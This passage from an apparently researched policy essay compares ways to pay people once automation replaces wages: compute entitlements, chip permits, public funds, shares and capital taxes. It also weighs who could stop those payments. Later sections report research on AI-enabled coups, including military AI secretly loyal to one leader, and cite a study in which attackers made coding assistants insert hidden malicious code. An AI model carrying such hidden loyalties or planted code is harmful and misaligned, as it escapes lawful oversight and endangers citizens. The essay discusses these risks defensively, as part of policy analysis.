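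A trillion tokens is an enormous amount by present standards. OpenAI's heaviest internal user uses about 100 billion a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), so a trillion would last that person ten months. At $1 per million tokens, a trillion would be worth $1 million. But if eight billion people each had a trillion, their tokens would be worth $8,000 trillion at that price, nearly 70 times what the world produces in a year, and there could never be enough buyers. Even if buyers spent the equivalent of today's entire annual world output on them, each person would get $15,000, and a million tokens would sell for 1.5 cents.

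If people were promised a fixed number of tokens, it would therefore be hard to predict how much money they would get. A fixed share of a country's chips would at least give them more computing power as the country built more chips.

### What a share of the chips would be worth

Estimates of how much computing a country uses are still too rough to base shares on. Salmon reports an estimate for Britain of 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, with national programmes meeting about 15% of demand. That 15% would be at least 5 billion hours, about 100 times what Isambard-AI could supply running nonstop for a year, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

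Suppose a country has ten million people and a million AI chips. The chips provide 8.76 billion hours of computing a year, or 876 hours per person. An hour rents for $3 and costs $2 to provide, including electricity, replacement chips and a normal return for the investor.

| | Hours per person | Rental price | Cost per hour | Sale value of a share | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 876 | $3 | $2 | $2,628 | $876 |
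| Ten times as many chips, much cheaper | 8,760 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $1,752 | $0 |
| Twice as many chips, but demand grows faster | 1,752 | $15 | $2 | $26,280 | $22,776 |

The last column matters because somebody has to cover the $2, or companies would stop building data centres. If taxpayers covered it, they would spend $1,752 per person to hand out computing power worth $2,628. Only the remaining $876 is rent that the government could give away without making anyone but the owners poorer.

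When chips become plentiful, the rent disappears. Each person has ten times as much computing, but it sells for a third less in total, and all of the proceeds go to covering costs. People would benefit from cheap AI, but they wouldn't need an entitlement to get it.

The entitlement would be valuable only if chips stay scarce. Like Sanders's fund, it would partly insure people against automation if Growiec and colleagues are right that chips and robots become the bottleneck. But robots, electricity or land might turn out to be scarce instead, in which case a fund that held all of these assets would protect people better than a share of the country's chips.

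### Using it or selling it

Someone who needs money for food and rent would have to sell their computing time. They couldn't save it for a better price, because unused hours are lost. Millions of people would be selling small amounts every day to a few cloud companies or brokers, who could probably keep a good part of the value. The government could avoid this by renting out all the capacity itself and sending people the money, but that would be a citizen dividend.

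A ban on sales would turn the entitlement into a service in kind and would be hard to enforce. A person could use their chips to write software or design products for a customer, which amounts to selling computing. Competition would push any earnings above the rental price back towards it, because under near-total automation everyone else with a share could make the same things.

So the case for handing out computing instead of cash can't rest mainly on income. Altman's argument is partly about giving people a stake and a say in what AI does. For instance, patients with a rare disease could pool their shares to look for a treatment that no company considers profitable. They could do the same with cash if somebody would rent them the chips, but a right to computing would protect them if the big providers refused or kept all their capacity for themselves.

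### Permits to build chips

Growiec and colleagues discuss Plan A, a proposal by Larsen and others in which countries cap the production of chips and robots and auction permits to companies. The companies can trade the permits, and the government pays the auction revenue to citizens as a dividend instead of giving them permits.

In this scenario, the United States allows 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit for one costs about $200,000. If the limit had been 20 million in 2031, companies would pay $12 trillion for the 60 million new permits. That is about $35,000 per American, roughly equal to total US wages today divided by the population. In *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast interview with two of the plan's authors, the dividend reaches $1 million a year and later $10 million. Rodriguez and Cox note that only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37. These figures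 describe a future that the plan's authors would like to see, so they are weak evidence of how much money permits would raise.

Growiec and colleagues consider the scheme equivalent to a tax on chips and robots that pays for a basic income. It would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies would have to pay before they build.

But the permits are valuable only because the cap keeps chips and robots scarce. Plan A proposes a cap for a different reason, to slow AI down while researchers work out how to make it safe. A government that cared only about income would have to weigh the dividend against slower growth and more expensive AI. Companies that already owned chips could also profit from the cap. If the cap raised the rental price of a chip from $3 to $5 an hour, a company with a million chips would earn another $17.5 billion a year without building anything, unless it had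 to buy permits for its existing chips too. And a country that introduced a cap by itself would lose new data centres to its neighbours, so Plan A depends on an international agreement.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) suggest a trading scheme that would instead reward efficient use of computing, partly because the race to build ever larger models has pushed out academics and smaller companies.

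### Who decides what runs on the chips

Even small public programmes can give people some independence from the big AI companies. National facilities supply just under a third of the computing that British academics use, according to Salmon. In the United States, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR to study AI coding assistants and found that attackers could make them insert hidden malicious code (NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*). A company that sells such assistants might not have wanted to fund that study.

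Small firms can also benefit from public compute. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports that the start-up Doubleword runs AI models on Isambard-AI at costs 90% to 95% below those of other leading providers. The university operates the machine, so it isn't a neutral source. Public funding of the chips may also explain much of the saving.

This independence doesn't extend to chips. Nvidia, AMD and Intel are partners in Britain's programme, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource*. The EU wants its gigafactories to reduce reliance on foreign technology, but it has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure hardware for them. India's government acknowledges on its Digital India website that advanced chips are "primarily manufactured in one country". A public data centre can help a start-up that Amazon or Microsoft won't serve, but not if the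 chip makers stop selling or their government forbids them to, as the United States has done with its most advanced chips for China.

The officials who allocate public computing also gain power over the people who use it. Britain's Sovereign AI fund invests in start-ups and can give each of them up to a million hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. At $3 an hour, that is worth $3 million, which a competitor that the fund turned down would have to pay itself. India pays the full computing bill for start-ups developing foundation models, the large models on which other AI products rely, but only 40% for other work, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. Governments that can't supply everyone have to choose, but a company that depends on the next allocation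 has good reason to avoid displeasing the ministry, just as Saudis with government jobs have reason to avoid displeasing the king.

A personal entitlement to computing power would make everyone who uses it dependent on whoever runs the machines. The operator could monitor people's use, restrict it or cut it off, whereas a government has little control over how people spend cash once they have received it. Some restrictions would be sensible, such as preventing people from using their share to attack a hospital's computers or design a weapon. But a government could use the same controls to block a trade union or an opposition party.

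Legislators could reduce the danger by fixing everyone's share in law, letting people choose among several independent operators, and giving them a right to appeal if they lose access. A bill released by the House Science Committee (2026) would require NAIRR to publish yearly reviews of its performance and governance. That would probably be enough protection for researchers, because most have a salary and can rent chips elsewhere, but far too little for people who depended on their computing share to pay for food.

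## The cases side by side: who is paid and who holds power

The institutions that could replace wages differ in how much they would pay and in who could stop the payments. To compare the amounts, take again the economy of 100 people with a total income of $5 million, where ten people own all the assets. Before automation, someone without assets had $30,875 a year. Now machines do nearly all the work, wages come to $2,500 a person, and the other $4.75 million, or $47,500 a person, is income from assets. The payment formula becomes:

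payment per person = public share × payout share × $47,500

### What each arrangement would pay

The results depend on these assumptions:

- The assets would sell for $47.5 million, so they earn 10% a year. Half of that income is rent and half is normal return.
- Nobody invests less or moves assets abroad because of the policy. There are no other taxes or benefits.
- Norwegian tax and fund: companies pay 22% on normal returns and 78% on rent, which together come to half of non-labour income. The state already has a large fund and passes on 46% of what it collects, the payout share in Norway's 2026 budget.
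- Alaskan dividend: the state also collects half and has a large fund. It passes on 44%, and 18% of that is cash.
- Gulf-style provision: the state owns all the assets, everyone is a citizen, and the payout share is Kuwait's 62%.
- Chinese-style ownership: the state owns 30% of the assets, receives 16% of the profit on them and passes all of that on.
- Public stake: a fund owns half of every company and pays out 5% of its value each year.
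- Individual shares: everyone has an equal, non-transferable part of half of every company, and companies pay out half of their profit.
- Capital tax with UBI: the government taxes all income from assets at 50% and pays out everything it collects.

| Arrangement | Public share | Payout share | Payment per person | Payment if the payout share were 90% | Payment if assets earned 5%, not 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
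| Private ownership, no new policy | 0% | none | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Norwegian tax and fund | 50% | 46% | $10,925 | $21,375 | $10,925 at first |
| Alaskan dividend | 50% | 44% | $10,450 | $21,375 | $10,450 at first |
| Gulf-style provision | 100% | 62% | $29,450 | $42,750 | $14,725 |
| Chinese-style ownership | 30% | 16% | $2,280 | $12,825 | $1,140 |
| 50% public stake | 50% | 50% | $11,875 | $21,375 | $11,875 at first |
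| Individual shares | 50% | 50% | $11,875 | $21,375 | $5,938 |
| Capital tax with UBI | 50% | 100% | $23,750 | $21,375 | $11,875 |

Five of the arrangements collect half of non-labour income, so they differ only in how much they pass on. A 50% tax and a 50% stake in every company raise the same amount. The Chinese-style state could pay more than five times as much without acquiring more shares.

Only Gulf-style provision restores the old income, because the state owns everything. But if only about 30 of the 100 people were citizens, as in Kuwait, each citizen would get about $98,000 and the other 70 people would get nothing.

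The form of the payment matters too. In the Alaskan case, only about $1,900 arrives as cash. The rest pays for services such as schools, which are valuable but can't be used to pay rent.

When the return on assets halves, UBI and dividends on individual shares halve immediately. The two large funds and the public stake pay a percentage of their value, so they can keep paying the same amount for a while. But the companies in the public fund would have to distribute all their profit to sustain this, and if share prices halved too, the payment would eventually fall as well. If the remaining income were only normal return, the Norwegian state would have no rent left to tax, and its yearly revenue would fall from $2.4 million to about $520,000.

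Norway's arrangement suits a country that starts early, since a state that started its fund only when wages collapsed would also have little to pay out. If it saved all of its first year's revenue and followed Norway's 3% rule, each person would get $713. After 20 years of this, with a 3% return after inflation, the payment would reach $14,250.

Growth helps everyone, but not equally. If automation tripled total income, a person without assets would have about $40,300 under the Norwegian arrangement, well above the old income, but $14,340 under the Chinese-style one, less than half the old income.

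Assuming that investors don't react makes the capital tax in particular look better. Dorrell cites research by IMF economists in which a 15% tax on capital income in Britain cost households more than twice as much income as it raised. A 50% tax could do much more damage, unless the government limited it to rents.

### Who could stop the money

The next table compares control. For every arrangement except the Gulf and Chinese ones, it assumes working elections and courts.

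| Arrangement | Who appoints company managers | Who votes the shares | Who can stop the payments | How people could restore them | Who controls compute and armed force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | Boards elected by owners | Private owners | There are none to stop | Vote for a new policy | Companies run compute; the government commands the army |
| Norwegian tax and fund | Boards elected by owners | Mostly private owners; the state votes its own stakes | A majority in parliament | Vote, or sue for legal benefits such as pensions | Companies; the government |
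| Alaskan dividend | Boards elected by owners | Mostly private owners | The legislature or the governor | Vote; a lawsuit failed in 2017 | Companies; the government |
| Gulf-style provision | The ruler and his appointees | State funds and companies | The ruler, by decree | No reliable way | The ruler controls the army and much of the compute |
| Chinese-style ownership | The party, in major state companies | State agencies | The party leadership | No reliable way | The party commands the army and can direct the companies |
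| 50% public stake | Boards elected by the public commission and private owners | The commission votes half | Congress, the president, or boards that withhold dividends | Vote; no legal right to a fixed sum | The government half owns the companies and commands the army |
| Individual shares | Boards elected by shareholders | Often fund managers | Company boards, or a legislature that takes the shares | Vote, or sue as owners | Companies; the government |
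| Capital tax with UBI | Boards elected by owners | Private owners | The legislature | Vote, or sue for what the law still promises | Companies; the government |

These cases suggest that state ownership can give the same people control of the economy and the army, that taxation leaves companies under private control, and that individual shares spread the income but may leave the votes with fund managers.

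The pattern holds only roughly. Norway's state owns about two thirds of the country's largest oil company, but voters can still replace the government, which also needs their taxes. China's Communist Party can influence companies in which the state owns almost nothing. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Chinese government's venture investments often come with decision-making rights.

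The American government, by contrast, has very little control over Intel despite owning 9.9% of it. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, reports that the government has no seat on the board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The rights attached to shares can therefore matter more than the number of shares. Citizens also need to know what their government owns, but according to Roytburg, at least four agencies hold the federal stakes, there is no consolidated list, and the rise in the Intel stake's value from $8.9 billion to $42 billion does not appear in any budget document.

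Growiec and colleagues find that, among the policies they compare, only universal basic capital changes who owns the machines. Taxes and basic income do not. But even people who own shares may not own the most valuable ones. Trammell and Patel pointed out in December 2025 that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in xAI, but Americans could not do so through their workplace retirement accounts. A large public fund can buy into private companies more easily than individuals can, but someone other than the citizens then votes the shares.

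Under every arrangement in the table, citizens have no direct control over armed force and rely on elections, courts and soldiers' willingness to refuse illegal orders.

### Seizing power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied how that last protection could fail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A small group with enough capable AI systems might not need the many people a coup normally requires. The danger is greatest if military or government systems obey a particular leader instead of the law, if somebody has secretly built loyalty to themselves into those systems, or if a few people keep the most capable AI to themselves. Politicians or company executives could have this kind of control.

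Hadshar develops the argument in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She notes that mature democracies almost never have coups. But that record comes entirely from a world in which plotters needed people to help them.

She also describes how wealth alone could concentrate power. A company or country with a monopoly on the best AI might grow so much faster than everyone else that it could ignore existing institutions. She calls such routes quite speculative. No company now earns as much as 1% of world output, and rivals might copy any breakthrough before its owner became rich enough to ignore those institutions.

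People might not notice a more gradual loss of power if their incomes were rising. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines candidates winning elections by offering the most generous benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Such a country would rank very high if countries were compared only by the payments people receive.

These scenarios may never happen. AI may turn out less capable than they require. People with power today, including voters, would resist losing it, and someone planning a coup might not trust AI systems to stay obedient. But the consequences could be very hard to reverse, so preventing these scenarios is worth some effort even if the chance of them is small.

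### Is the state or the company more dangerous?

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two opposite ways advanced AI could destroy a free society. AI could give a government so much power to watch and control people that they can no longer restrain it, or it could make private groups so capable that the government loses its authority. The first danger is an argument against state ownership of AI companies, and the second is an argument for it.

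People who fear the state more than companies can point out that it already has an army, police and prisons. Someone who dislikes a company can often buy from another one or ask the government to regulate it, but few people can easily leave their country. If the government also owned the companies and paid everyone's income, its opponents would have nowhere to earn a living. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials.

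People who fear companies more can reply that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that private firms make many of the most important decisions about advanced AI, including what to build and when to release it. Governments can restrain them, for example with chip export controls, but may not keep doing so. The Biden administration introduced controls on some advanced models in January 2025, and its successor declined to enforce them. Even Dario Amodei, whose company gains from the present situation, said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in the industry, according to Fortune (2026).

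On present evidence, the state is a greater danger than AI companies. Governments have used their armies and police against their own people many times, and no AI company has comparable forces. That could change if companies supplied the systems that run the army and could secretly control them.

The two might also merge. Carvalho describes a scenario in which governments shield AI companies from ordinary rules because countries are competing, then draw them into the security services. The resulting organisations could punish a country by cutting off its access to AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant imagines the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government that uses it for surveillance. Private ownership would offer little protection in either case, because the companies and the government would want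 the same thing.

### What safeguards can do

A constitution can protect a payment from an ordinary majority if it covers the payment itself. Alaska's constitution protects only the fund's principal, and legislators have cut the dividend repeatedly. An amendment could entitle each resident to an equal part of, say, 3% of the fund's average value. Residents could then sue if they didn't receive it, and the payment would fall if the fund shrank. This works only while the government obeys the courts. Kuwait had a constitution and an elected parliament, but the emir suspended the parliament in 2024.

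Norway's central bank runs the country's oil fund, which makes it harder for ministers to steer money to favoured companies, but parliament still decides how much to spend. The independence of a fund's managers depends on who appoints them. Under Sanders's bill, one party could choose them all. Long, staggered terms would make that harder.

Norway's fund may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any company. If the United States applied that limit but still wanted the public to own half of every AI company, it would need five separate funds. A president who wanted to vote half of a company's shares would then have to win over all five. Different bodies could run them, such as the federal government, groups of states and the members of pension schemes. Huang and Manning also suggest that cities create their own AI investment pools. However, several funds would cost more to run than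 one, and one party could still gain control of them all if it won enough elections. Separate funds would also find it harder to act together when a company was doing something dangerous.

Non-voting shares would give the public income without giving the government control, but the public would lose its say over AI. Tax inspectors and courts would have to stop the remaining owners from diverting profits, as some owners did in Russia in the 1990s. These shares are therefore safest in countries that already tax companies well.

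*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that any authority for AI systems to make decisions should expire unless somebody renews it. Payments should instead continue unless legislators vote to stop them, unlike Alaska's dividend, which needs approval every year. This would matter most during a political crisis, when a legislature may be unable to pass anything. *The Digital Gorilla* also recommends public AI infrastructure, so that governments and citizens don't depend entirely on private companies.

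Competition between companies can also limit their power, and Carvalho considers competition policy critical. But breaking up AI developers might not be enough. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) finds that the industry becomes more concentrated further up the supply chain. The smaller developers created by a breakup could all still depend on the same chip supplier.

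All these safeguards are easier to obtain while employers and governments still need workers because, as 80,000 Hours notes, strikes would have no force if machines did all the work. If automation never arrives, a country that spent 20 years building a fund would have consumed less than it could have, but it would still own the fund. A constitutional right to part of a fund's income would cost even less.

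### Combining several sources of income

People would be safer if no single institution could stop all their income. Suppose citizens hold 20% of every company in the 100-person economy through shares they can't sell, and companies distribute half of their profit. Each person receives $4,750 in dividends. The government taxes the remaining 80% of asset income at 40% and pays out 80% of the revenue, which gives each person another $12,160.

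| What happens | Dividends | Government payment | Total, without wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources pay | $4,750 | $12,160 | $16,910 |
| The legislature stops its payment | $4,750 | $0 | $4,750 |
| Company boards withhold dividends | $0 | $12,160 | $12,160 |
| Capital tax with UBI, for comparison | $0 | $23,750 | $23,750 |

The combination claims 52% of the income from assets, against 50% for the capital tax with UBI. It still pays less, because companies keep half of the profit on citizens' shares and the government keeps a fifth of its revenue. But the legislature could not take everything away in a single vote. A larger individual stake would give people more protection against the government but make them more dependent on company boards. A country with reliable courts and an unstable legislature might prefer larger individual stakes, while a country where owners often cheat small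 shareholders might rely more on taxes.

The two sources protect people only if the same group can't seize both. A government that had taken power by force could cancel the UBI and confiscate the shares. The safety of people's incomes therefore depends as much on the rules for military AI as on the rules for taxes and dividends. 80,000 Hours recommends training AI systems to follow the law, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions, such as legislatures and outside auditors, access to the most capable systems.
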